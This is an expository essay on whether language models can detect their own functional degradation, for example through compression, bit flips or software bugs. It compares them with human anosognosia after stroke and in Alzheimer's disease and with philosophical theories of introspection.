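# Whether artificial systems can be aware of their own functional degradation

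## What functional degradation is, and what awareness of it would take

Functional degradation is a decline in what a system can do compared with what it could do before. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can degrade when engineers compress it to save memory, when a faulty chip corrupts some of its stored numbers, or when a software bug discards part of the text it is working from. Here, awareness of the loss means that the system contains information about it and can use or report that information, whether or not the system feels anything.

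Some patients lose the use of a limb after a stroke and do not notice, a condition called anosognosia. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) uses the term for its tests of whether compressed language models can identify their own compression. A model that could flag its own decline might have shortened Anthropic's search for three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how user complaints prompted the investigation, while the company's own evaluations missed what users were seeing.

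### Loss, limit, error and doubt

Suppose a system answers a fixed set of questions under fixed conditions. If its accuracy was A₀ at an earlier time and is A₁ now, its degradation on that set is A₀ − A₁. Several things that look like degradation involve only A₁, not the change from A₀.

Functional degradation is a decline from a system's earlier performance, which distinguishes it from a single error and from a fixed limit. A healthy model that gets nine sums in ten right still gets the tenth wrong, without any decline. A fixed limit is a score that was always low. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that a very small model, with half a billion parameters, solved 24 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems at full precision and 7 percent after compression. The model's failures at full precision reflect a fixed limit, so only the 17-point drop is degradation.

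Ordinary uncertainty concerns a particular answer, as when a model gives an obscure date with low confidence. A damaged model could even be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gets 60 percent of answers right and reports 60 percent confidence, that confidence accurately reflects its present performance but does not indicate that it used to get 90 percent right.

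Diagnosing dementia requires comparing patients with their earlier selves. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, requires a "significant cognitive decline from a previous level of performance", as *A retrospective classification of diagnoses in terms of DSM-5* quotes it, and concern from the patient, an informant or the clinician. Often nobody tested the patient earlier. According to *The 10/66 Dementia Research Group's fully operationalised DSM-IV dementia computerized diagnostic algorithm*, clinicians can then rely only on an informant's account of how the person used to be, and an impairment that dates from birth or early life does not count as dementia.

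With software, the degraded system may not, strictly speaking, be "the same system" as the intact one. Engineers who compress a model make a new file and usually keep the old one, so the compressed copy never had the original's higher score. Its degradation is a loss relative to the original. Researchers can therefore run the intact and damaged versions side by side on identical inputs, which neurologists cannot do with a patient.

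### How a language model computes, and how it loses function

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token in the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its weights, which are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. The temporary values computed along the way, called activations, vary with the input. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random from the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

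An ordinary language model keeps no record of how well it did in the past, so it has no baseline to compare its current performance against unless someone puts old scores into its training data or context.

Quantization, the form of compression that researchers have studied most closely in this connection, stores the weights with fewer bits. With b bits there are 2ᵇ values available, so 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. In the simplest scheme the values lie on an even grid with a step of

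s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1),

and every weight moves to the nearest point on it. If the weights run from −1 to 1, the 4-bit step is about 0.13 and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. With 8 bits the step is about 0.008 and the same weight becomes 0.302. Each shift is small, but a model uses billions of weights, and the rounding errors of one layer feed into the next.

Pruning deletes individual weights, usually by setting to zero the ones that seem to matter least. Layer removal deletes whole layers, so the activations skip a stage of processing. Noise in the weights may come from an experimenter who adds random numbers or from hardware that flips a stored bit. The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on its position. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives roughly 0.504, while flipping the top bit of the exponent gives a number with 39 digits.

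None of these changes guarantees a loss of function. Izawa and colleagues tested the general abilities of several models after compressing them to 4 bits. With a careful compression method, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, dropped 0.3 points on one broad test and gained 0.6 on another. With plain rounding, the larger Qwen3-32B fell 43.3 points from a starting score of 69.1. A model that reports "my weights are compressed" may therefore be right and still have lost almost no ability. Engineers of dependable computers have long distinguished faults, errors and failures, as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues do in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In those terms, a badly rounded weight resembles a fault, which may produce a wrong activation (an error), which may in turn lead to a wrong answer that reaches the user (a failure).

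Function can also fail outside the weights. In one of the 2025 incidents at Anthropic, the code that picks the next token sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. On that description, the network worked correctly and the error came afterwards, so the activations that led up to the bad choice would have held no trace of it. Any evidence available to the model would have been in the text it processed next.

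A model can also lose abilities within a single session. It works from a limited stretch of text, its context, and in a very long conversation the relevant passage may be hard to pick out from everything else or may fall out of the context entirely. The weights are intact, and a new session restores the ability. Software faults can produce similar symptoms without any overload. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its programming tool, Claude Code, to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach, and that users complained of forgetfulness and repetition.

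### Four questions to ask of any case

The word "aware" covers several different abilities. The four questions below are a working way to distinguish them, not an established taxonomy.

1. Trace: does the loss leave a difference inside the system or in its output?
2. Effect: does that trace change what the system does?
3. Report: can the system report it?
4. Recognition: does the system recognise it as a loss of its own ability?

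Degradation means a fall in scores, so it always leaves a trace over enough test questions. But it may not leave one when the system would need it, in the activations of a single pass or in a single piece of text. Izawa and colleagues found clear traces of quantization in their models' activations but hardly any in the text the models wrote. Even a trace in the activations can't inform a self-report without a readout, the step through which the trace affects what the model writes about itself.

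An effect of degradation can look much like awareness of it. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compressed a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At 3 bits, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, and its reasoning grew four and a half times longer, with many more words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". In 139 of its 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

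The loss from compression changes the model's behaviour in a way that resembles double-checking for errors, but there is little reason to count this behaviour as information about the loss. Lotfi and colleagues gave the compressed and full-precision models identical text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two differed most on these words of hesitation, and at points where the full-precision model was already close to undecided. Rounding noise seems to push close choices towards more hesitation. When the researchers lowered the probability of fifty such words, this kind of failure became up to 58 percent rarer and accuracy rose. If the hesitation were a useful self-check, suppressing it should have made the results worse.

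The reverse case, a report with no further effect, also exists. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subsystem in a self-driving car that monitors the car's operation and reports errors but cannot change how the car drives.

To recognize that it has degraded, a system would have to represent the problem as its own, rather than attribute it to a hard question or a broken tool. It would also have to compare its current performance with a baseline.

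### Three routes to the information

A system could learn of a loss by detecting an internal signal, observing its own output, taking an outside test, or being told by others. When it relies on an internal signal, its activations lead to its report without any intermediate text that others could read. Learning about oneself in this way is introspection, though philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the exact criteria.

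A model on the output route reads what it has written and draws a conclusion, as a person might infer tiredness from a page full of typing mistakes. This inference can fail if the clues are misleading. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were judging the sentence's style, which came from the request. A model that looks over a page of bad sums could similarly blame difficult problems for errors caused by its own degradation.

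Anthropic learned of degradation from outside, in 2025 and again in 2026, when users noticed a change. In 2026, neither the staff's own use of the product nor the internal evaluations reproduced the change at first. The information reached the company's engineers, but it would have reached the model only if someone had written it into the model's context or training data.

### An invented case: from 90 percent to 60

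Take an imaginary model that gets 90 sums in every 100 right. Engineers compress it, and now it gets 60 right.

A single answer carries only a weak trace of the damage. The intact model errs on one sum in ten and the compressed model on four in ten, so an observer who starts at even odds should put the chance of compression at 80 percent after one wrong answer, or 40 percent after one right answer. Eight mistakes in a batch of twenty sums are much stronger evidence, because the intact model would do that badly only about once in 2,400 batches. The model could in principle run the same calculation on its own output. It would need to identify its wrong answers, which requires the damaged arithmetic unless it has another way to check, and it would need a source for the intact model's accuracy of 90 percent. The activations might carry a stronger trace before the model has answered anything.

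The compressed model might write longer workings and also use a calculator more often. The longer workings may be a by-product of rounding noise, like the hesitation that Lotfi and colleagues observed. The calculator use would be more interesting if it occurred on just those sums that the model would now get wrong without it, because information about the weakness would then be guiding the model's behaviour, whether or not the model reported it.

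If someone then asks the model whether anything is wrong and it answers "I am impaired," the answer is true, but the impairment may have played no part in producing it. The prompt may have mentioned the compression or hinted at it. Some of the questions that Izawa and colleagues put to their models begin by stating a 50 percent chance that the model has been modified. At those odds, a model that always answers "modified" is right half the time.

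A model's description of itself can also come from its training text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They attribute this to imitation of how human writers describe their work. People have also written a great deal about how compression affects language models, and a model trained on that literature can describe its own weaknesses fluently, and possibly correctly, without access to any of them.

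If a compressed model and its uncompressed twin both answer "I am impaired" in 70 trials out of 100, the answer carries no information about the compression, even though it is true whenever the compressed model gives it. Awareness of the loss therefore requires a difference between the twins' answers. That difference is not sufficient, because damage can also disturb how a model chooses between answers and push it towards "yes" regardless of what the question means.

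Recognition would require a statement closer to "I get about six sums in ten right, I used to get nine, and the change is in me", and the statement would have to depend on the facts. It should have been different if accuracy had fallen to 75 percent instead, or if the model had lost its French and kept its arithmetic.

### Functional awareness and felt experience

The discussion so far treats awareness as a capacity that experiments can measure. Li, Shi and colleagues define it similarly, as a system's ability to represent and reason about its own states and abilities. They distinguish it from consciousness, which involves a subjective point of view, and note that having a computational model of oneself differs from having human-like subjective self-awareness. Comșa and Shanahan similarly write of a model's "internal states" rather than "mental states", so that their definition doesn't assume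 an answer to the question of consciousness.

A phone with a battery-health display can pass all four tests, yet hardly anyone would conclude that it feels its battery ageing. It estimates how much charge the battery now holds (a trace), compares that with the capacity of a new one (a baseline) and shows the owner "82 percent" (a report). Some phones also slow the processor to protect an ageing battery (an effect). A language model that passed the same tests would be far more complicated than a phone, and on theories that tie consciousness to self-monitoring, passing might be some evidence that the model was conscious. On other theories it would be no evidence, and there is no agreed test that could decide between these theories.

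A system's failure to detect its own degradation also leaves open whether it has experiences. Someone who cannot move an arm may sincerely deny the paralysis. That person is awake, talks, and has many kinds of experiences, but lacks the information that the arm no longer works.

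## How people lose abilities without knowing it

Neurologists have described patients who are unaware of a serious disability since the 1880s. In the 1890s the Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton wrote about a 69-year-old woman who did not notice that she had gone deaf from damage to both temporal lobes, and he later wrote about patients who were blind without knowing it. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914, from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He used it for stroke patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed (hemiplegia). Neurologists now also use it for unawareness of many other losses, including memory loss in Alzheimer's disease.

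### Paralysis, blindness and failing memory

Patients can keep denying their paralysis even when it is tested directly. *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (Besharati, 2015) describes interviews with two women three days after their strokes. One said she had just moved her paralysed left arm. When Besharati objected that it had not moved, the woman answered that Besharati hadn't been paying attention. The other agreed to clap her hands, lifted her left hand with her right, slapped it, and said she had clapped.

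People with Anton syndrome are blind but do not realize it. Their eyes work and their pupils react to light, but the visual areas at the back of the brain are damaged. They walk into furniture, describe people who are not there and blame poor lighting. The syndrome is rare, with only 28 published cases. One patient was a six-year-old boy with a degenerative brain disease who could barely read the top letters of an eye chart from three feet away but kept denying that anything was wrong with his sight.

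Memory loss in Alzheimer's disease comes on slowly, so there is no single moment when the patient could discover it. According to *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020), people who don't know about their decline tend to follow treatment less well, expose themselves to more danger and move into institutions earlier. Similarly, stroke patients who don't know that they are paralysed may refuse treatment, and Besharati cites studies that link their unawareness to longer hospital stays and a poorer chance of living independently.

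### Unawareness, denial and indifference

A person in psychological denial knows about their disability at some level but keeps it out of mind because it is distressing. In anosognosia, the brain damage itself is thought to prevent the person from recognizing the disability. The two can look alike from the outside, and denial is hard to rule out in someone who has just lost the use of an arm.

Some physical evidence counts against the idea that patients are unaware of their paralysis only because they do not want to know about it. Stimulating the balance organs, for instance by running ice-cold water into the left ear, can briefly make a patient aware of the paralysis. It is hard to see why cold water would suspend a wish not to know. Besharati also found that patients became more aware of their paralysis after an experimenter put them in a negative mood, but not after a positive one. If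 the unawareness served to protect patients from distress, one would expect distress to strengthen it.

Anosognosia for paralysis is found more often after damage to the right half of the brain than the left, but part of this difference may come from the tests. Most tests of awareness are interviews, and damage on the left often impairs language. When researchers used drawings of everyday actions instead of spoken questions, 40 percent of 33 patients with left-sided damage showed signs of unawareness, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025). This weakens another common argument, that self-protection can't fully explain anosognosia because left-sided damage causes it less often, even though losing the right arm is at least as bad for most people.

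Emotion still seems to play some part, and Besharati argues that theories that leave it out are incomplete. In Alzheimer's disease, unaware patients score lower on depression and anxiety, according to *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*. Denial would produce this pattern, but so would simple unawareness, since people do not grieve over losses they don't know about.

Babinski also named a milder, related condition, anosodiaphoria, in which patients acknowledge the deficit but don't seem to care. They may say that their left arm is paralysed and then behave as if it made no difference. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* describes a proposed continuum from this lack of concern to denial. Unskilled people who overrate themselves are a different case, because they haven't lost an ability.

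### How clinicians measure unawareness

The standard test of whether patients know they are paralysed is an interview that the examiner scores. On a scale that Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, a patient scores 0 for mentioning the paralysis in reply to an open question about complaints, 1 for mentioning it only when asked about the strength of the limbs, 2 for admitting it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 for not admitting it even then. Doctors can use the scale at a bedside with no equipment. Beccherle and colleagues point out that its low scores are ambiguous, because a patient in pain may talk about the pain first and still know that the arm is paralysed. Patients interviewed several times may also learn which answers the examiner expects.

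A different method compares the patient's answers with those of someone who knows the patient well. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* uses a questionnaire with 15 yes-or-no questions about difficulties in daily life, nine on memory and six on other abilities. The patient and the informant answer separately, and the score is the number of questions on which they disagree.

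Suppose a patient with early Alzheimer's disease reports four of the fifteen difficulties. Her daughter reports the same four and seven more, five of them about memory. The mother's discrepancy score is 7 out of 15, made up of 5 out of 9 for memory and 2 out of 6 for the other difficulties.

The method assumes that the daughter's answers are correct. If she is exhausted and has exaggerated three of the difficulties, the score should have been 4 instead of 7. The method also counts a disagreement the same way whichever of them reports the difficulty. If the mother had reported one more difficulty that her daughter had never noticed, the score would have risen to 8, even though that answer would show more awareness (or more worry).

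Researchers can assess the mother's awareness of her memory without relying on the daughter, by comparing the mother's prediction with her result. If she predicts that she will recall 12 words from a list of 20 and then recalls 5, she has overestimated by 7. Healthy people also misjudge unfamiliar tests, so researchers need to compare her error with theirs. If healthy people of her age overestimate by 2 words on average, that leaves 5 words of her overestimate to explain.

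Estimates of how common unawareness is vary because each method measures something slightly different, and clinicians have not agreed on the best one for Alzheimer's disease. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* collects the studies of left-sided damage, and *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* gives a range for Alzheimer's disease.

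| Patients | Method | Share unaware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis, right-sided damage | Various interviews and tests, across studies | 15 to 54% | Beccherle and colleagues |
| Paralysis, first days and weeks | Interview; unaware only if the patient needs a demonstration (score of 2 or more) | 10 to 18% | Besharati |
| Paralysis, 58 patients with right-sided damage | The same patients at 3 days, 1 week and 6 months | 38%, 18%, 5% | Besharati |
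| Paralysis, left-sided damage | Various, 16 group studies | 3.6 to 50% | *Anosognosia for motor deficits* |
| Alzheimer's dementia | Various; higher when mild unawareness counts | 20 to 80% | *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms* |

The reported rate of unawareness depends heavily on the criterion. A patient who never mentions the paralysis but acknowledges it as soon as someone asks about the arm counts as unaware under a loose rule and as aware under the strict one in the second row. Timing matters at least as much. Vocat and colleagues, whose study supplies the third row, found that unawareness had mostly gone within six months, so a clinic that tests on day three will report several times the rate of one that tests half a year later. For Alzheimer's disease, nobody yet has good figures by method or stage, and a range of 20 to 80 percent shows little more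 than that the problem is common.

### When the brain misses that the arm has stayed still

One explanation of denied paralysis starts from a standard model of how the brain controls movement. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review the experiments that bear on it. In outline, an ordinary movement goes like this:

1. A person intends to raise the left arm, and the motor areas of the brain send a command to the muscles.
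2. From a copy of that command, the brain predicts how the movement will feel and look.
3. Signals come back from the eyes, skin and joints about what the arm did.
4. A comparator, meaning whatever process in the brain sets the two against each other, checks the prediction against those signals.

If they match, the person has the ordinary sense of having moved. If they don't, something has gone wrong and the person notices.

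When the arm is paralysed, the brain still sends the command and forms the prediction, but the arm does not move. In a patient who is aware of the paralysis, the comparator detects a large mismatch. In a patient with anosognosia, on this account, the comparison fails, so only the prediction shapes the experience and the patient feels a movement that never happened. This would explain why the woman in Besharati's interview was so sure that she had moved her arm and that her examiner had missed it.

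A rival account places the fault earlier, in the intention to move. If the patient never intends to move the arm, the brain makes no prediction, and even a working comparator would find no mismatch. The two accounts disagree about whether a patient who says "I'm moving it" is really trying to move the arm.

Garbarini and colleagues tested this with a drawing task, which Beccherle and colleagues describe. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the two movements interfere with each other and the lines become oval. The researchers asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand while drawing circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand drew nothing, yet the lines still came out oval. Some motor plan for the paralysed hand must have been active, which fits the comparator account better than its rival.

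Brain scans have been less decisive. Berti and colleagues found that damage to areas involved in planning and monitoring movement distinguished unaware patients, whereas Karnath and colleagues found that only damage to the insula did, a region that other researchers connect with bodily feeling. Vocat and colleagues linked unawareness in the first days to damage around the insula, and longer-lasting unawareness to damage in the premotor areas, which help plan movement.

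The account covers only an attempt to move and the seconds after it. Even if it is right about that, it does not explain why a patient who has watched the arm fail a dozen times may still expect to walk to the shops. It also does not cover losses unrelated to movement. Many people with damage on the right side of the brain stop attending to the left side of space, a condition called neglect. The survey in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* suggests that they are unaware of their neglect more often than of their paralysis.

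### An outdated record of one's own abilities

The Cognitive Awareness Model adds a lasting record of a person's abilities to the comparison. Agnew and Morris proposed it in 1998, and Morris and Mograbi reworked it in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* (2013). As *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* describes the model, being aware of one's abilities requires a "personal database" of what one can do, information about how one is doing now, a comparator that detects a difference between the two, and a process that updates the database.

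A woman who has always had a good memory, and knows it, might come home from the shop without three of the four things she went for. The comparator finds a mismatch between this failure and her record of herself, so she realises that she has forgotten something she would once have remembered. If this goes on for some weeks, the updating process revises the record, and when her doctor asks, she says that her memory has got worse.

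The sequence can break at the comparator, in which case the woman forgets the shopping and doesn't notice anything odd about it. Morris and Mograbi call this executive anosognosia because the comparator depends on the brain's executive system, which is largely frontal and which directs attention and monitors what one is doing.

Awareness can also fail later, at the updating step, a failure called mnemonic anosognosia. A patient notices that she has forgotten the shopping, and may be quite upset about it, but she doesn't update her record of her own abilities. A month later she tells the doctor that her memory is fine, because she still uses her old baseline as her estimate of how well it works now.

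Lenzoni and colleagues consider this second failure the main one in Alzheimer's disease. They call the result a "petrified self", a self-image that is stable but out of date. They have since explained that they did not mean that people with dementia are frozen or incapable of change. Early on, the disease damages the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, while general knowledge about one's life from long ago holds up better. They also list a third form, primary anosognosia, in which the connections that feed information into awareness, or regulate it, have broken down.

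The two main failures should have different effects just after a test. A patient whose comparator has failed should keep overestimating her performance even when she can see her result. If only the updating has failed, she should correct her estimate and then lose the correction. Lenzoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with Alzheimer's disease estimated their memory more accurately after taking a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates were as inaccurate as at the start. In another study, training improved both the patients' memory and their judgement of it, but they still predicted better scores than they got.

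That is good evidence for a failure of updating, but it doesn't rule out a faulty comparator. In two further studies that Lenzoni and colleagues review, patients judged their overall score fairly well but were poor at telling which answers they had got right. Scans also link unawareness in Alzheimer's disease to frontal areas as well as the hippocampus, and to weakened connections between them. Updating and comparison probably both fail, often in the same person.

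### Knowing in one way and not in another

Patients are seldom unaware of everything. Some people paralysed on one side by a stroke deny the paralysis but accept every other consequence of the stroke, while others deny all of it. Beccherle and colleagues write that some patients know about the paralysis in their leg but not in their arm, and that the reverse is rarer. *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness* describes people with Alzheimer's disease who admit to difficulties in one area but not in another, and reports that they misjudge their memory most often. Damage to a single monitor for the whole mind would not easily produce this pattern. Damage to one of several monitors might, and so might the loss of one of several sources of information that a single monitor relies on.

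Patients' behaviour can also contradict what they say about their paralysis. Some explicitly deny it but behave as though they know the arm will not move. Others say they are paralysed and then try to get up and walk. Psychologists use the term implicit awareness for knowledge that affects what patients do but not what they report.

The wording of a question also affects how much awareness patients show. Besharati and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, tested 17 patients with anosognosia for paralysis and 17 patients with right-sided strokes who did not have it. The unaware patients showed more awareness of their own paralysis when questioned from a third-person perspective than from a first-person one. Earlier studies had used similar questions, such as how well the examiner would manage a task if the examiner were in the patient's state. A patient who claims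 they can tie a knot may concede that someone else with the same arm could not.

These patients therefore have information about their disability that they don't express when asked in the first person. But "more aware" means only that they did better on the third-person questions than on the first-person ones. It doesn't mean that they answered the third-person questions as well as anyone else. The effect also varies from person to person. In a related experiment in Besharati's thesis, most unaware patients recognised disability better in another patient than in themselves, but three of the 19 tended to show the opposite pattern.

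Besharati and colleagues had already found in 2016 that people with this condition are impaired at taking a third-person perspective. The thesis suggests that the two results are compatible because working out unaided how things look to another person is harder than answering a question that already supplies that viewpoint. If so, patients stay unaware partly because they do not step outside their own point of view unless someone prompts them to. This is plausible, but Besharati adds that nobody had yet tested directly whether they can do so spontaneously.

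### Watching oneself fail to move

In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a woman with severe anosognosia while an examiner asked her to move her paralysed arm, and then played her the film. She became aware of the paralysis at once and was still aware of it a month later. Seeing the motionless arm directly, when the examiner brought it into her good field of view, had made no difference. Unlike that direct view, the film showed her from outside, and it showed an attempt that was already over, so no fresh intention to move could compete with what she saw.

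This was only one patient, soon after her stroke, when many patients recover anyway. Besharati's thesis and the 2015 article based on it, *Another perspective on anosognosia*, extended the method to two more patients.

The first was a woman of 88. After she watched the first film, 15 days after her stroke, her score for the arm fell from 8 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale of unawareness. Five days later it was back at 8. A second showing brought it down to 1, and she cried and said that she couldn't move her arm. The next day it was 5, although she could still describe the session and what she had felt on realising the truth. By day 41 she was fully aware of the paralysis in her arm, but she still maintained that she could walk and said that the bars on the bed and the chair were stopping her. She accepted that she couldn't walk after three more sessions with film that included her leg. At the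 last check, 82 days after the stroke and about three and a half weeks after the final film, she was aware of both impairments.

The second patient was a man of 70 who saw his film 89 days after his stroke, when spontaneous recovery was much less likely. Three tests over the previous weeks had shown no change. He began to admit his weakness while the film was running. His measured awareness of what his left arm could do then improved gradually. For two-handed actions, the improvement over his earlier scores became statistically significant only two weeks later, and it was still present at the last test, 24 days after the film. On the same day he also watched a film of another paralysed man and judged him correctly. When the examiner asked whether that man had managed to reach out with his left hand, he answered, "No, it is impossible."

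Three patients without a control group cannot establish that a treatment works, and both of the later patients also had emotional support from an examiner they had come to trust. The woman's scores are still informative. Natural recovery is an unlikely explanation, because her scores dropped at each showing and rebounded in between. She probably wasn't just learning the expected answers from hearing the same questions before and after each film either, because her answers about the arm improved but those about the leg didn't. Most likely, the film gave her the information each time, and she needed repetition to retain it. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, from 2025, finds video feedback and practice with one's own errors more promising than other treatments, though results overall are very mixed. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects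 of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* warns that awareness gained this way can fluctuate.

### When the complaint comes before the test result

Conversely, some people are sure that their memory or thinking has declined, but their test scores are normal. Doctors call this subjective cognitive decline. One reason is that standard tests compare people with others of the same age, whereas people compare themselves with how they used to be. Someone who used to be far above average can lose a lot of ability and still score in the normal range, so their own comparison is better for detecting the decline.

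A person's complaint about their own memory is a reason to look more closely, but it is a weak predictor of dementia and a poor basis for a diagnosis. Although people who make this complaint are at higher risk, most do not develop dementia in the years that follow, because anxiety, low mood, poor sleep and ordinary ageing all cause the same complaint.

When tests show a problem, it is often more worrying if the person doesn't complain of it. People with mild cognitive impairment have a measurable decline but can still live independently. Most of the long-term studies in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* found that those who were less aware of their difficulties were more likely to develop dementia. However, one study that followed patients for two years found that unawareness of memory loss was a poor predictor of dementia.

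*Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, a meta-analysis, proposes a sequence that would connect the two findings. People notice the first subtle changes and complain about them, and then their awareness begins to fail. The pooled figures are consistent with this sequence. Compared with healthy people, awareness was lower by 0.56 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) in people with mild memory impairment, and by 1.39 in those with mild Alzheimer's disease. However, these figures compare groups at different stages and don't follow the same people over time.

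The two states can also overlap. *Awareness of episodic memory and meta-cognitive profiles*, a study of people who did not yet have clear symptoms, found that some who complained about their memory still overestimated how well they would do on a test. They had noticed a decline but underestimated its extent.

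## Theories of self-knowledge applied to a failing system

People who complain about their memory but score normally on tests seem to know something that the tests don't detect. Philosophers disagree about how anyone knows such things. Some think we perceive our own minds through a kind of inner sense, while others think we interpret ourselves from much the same evidence we use to interpret other people. They developed these theories for healthy minds, mostly to explain knowledge of beliefs and feelings, but the theories lead to different predictions about a system that has lost an ability.

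### A model that guesses its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan describe a case on which the theories disagree, in which a language model infers its own temperature from a sentence it has just written. Temperature takes effect at the last step of generating a token. The network gives each possible next token a score z, and the sampling program divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

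pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the first has an 87 percent chance of being chosen and the last a 2 percent chance. At 1.5, the chances are 56 and 15 percent, so unlikely tokens turn up more often.

The temperature acts after the network has finished processing a token, as did the bug that made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token. The only evidence of the temperature available to the model is in its output, which it processes as it continues the text.

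Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature. They then told it that it had such a setting. In the examples they print, it answered correctly at 0.5, but at 1.5 it rambled and never reached an answer. Finally, they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5 it wrote a line about hordes stampeding for love and answered "high". Both answers were correct, but Comșa and Shanahan say the model also made mistakes and they were not measuring its accuracy.

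### An inner scanner

In *Introspection*, a chapter of *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*, Armstrong (1968) compares introspection to sense perception. Perception gives us beliefs about our surroundings, and introspection gives us beliefs about what is currently happening in our minds. If mental states are brain states, then introspection is the brain scanning itself. Armstrong argues that the scanning must be distinct from the state it scans, because a mental state cannot be aware of itself. A further scanner could check the first, but the mind is finite, so there is always a last scanner that nothing scans.

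Because a mental state and the awareness of it are distinct, a person can be wrong about their own state. Armstrong's example is a person whose fear causes the mistaken belief that he is angry. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody else can observe the state directly, but Armstrong expected that a better science of the brain could expose them. He discusses errors but not breakdowns. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, point out that if there is a mechanism for self-awareness, it could also be missing or out of order while the person's intelligence remained intact.

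If a model has an internal monitor for its arithmetic, it can detect a loss of arithmetic as long as the monitor still works. If the same damage disables the monitor, the model may receive no signal, or a false signal that all is well. Damage to the monitor alone could cause a false alarm, and an ability that no monitor covers can disappear without any signal. The theory fits stroke patients who know that their leg is paralysed but don't know that their arm is. It would also fit almost any other pattern, so it makes testable predictions only once someone specifies which monitors a system has and what each covers.

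Armstrong also describes what a creature would have to do to show that it was aware of its own state. He begins with someone who can tell by touch whether a piece of glass is brittle. Besides sorting the pieces correctly, this person must recognise breaking when it happens and handle the brittle pieces in a way that prevents it, because they could sort the pieces without knowing what the difference is. Similarly, to show that they are aware of their anger, people must respond differently when they are angry, recognise angry behaviour in themselves and others, and take steps that would calm anger in particular, such as putting their head in cold water.

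A compressed model that used a calculator only for the sums it would otherwise get wrong could pass a version of this test, if it also recognised a wrong sum as wrong. Armstrong didn't think introspection required language, and he found it plausible that animals and young children are aware of their pains.

On his theory, the temperature guess isn't introspection, because introspection is direct and Gemini inferred the temperature from the style of a sentence.

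### Whether a rational mind could be blind to itself

Sydney Shoemaker argued against the view that we perceive our own mental states through an inner sense. According to *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004), anyone who holds this view must accept that mental states cause our beliefs about them and can exist without our knowing about them. If so, a fully rational person who understands what a belief is could still have no introspective access to their own beliefs. Such a person could discover their beliefs only as others do, for example by watching their own behaviour. Shoemaker called this condition self-blindness and argued that it is impossible.

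Byrne and Paul set out his main argument, which concerns an imaginary man called George. Suppose George is rational but self-blind.

1. George sees that it would be absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", so he never says such things.
2. He also sees that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?"
3. If he goes on in this way, nothing he says or does will distinguish him from a person with ordinary self-knowledge.
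4. We would then have no way to tell that we are not all self-blind. Shoemaker thinks it more reasonable to conclude that George was never self-blind.

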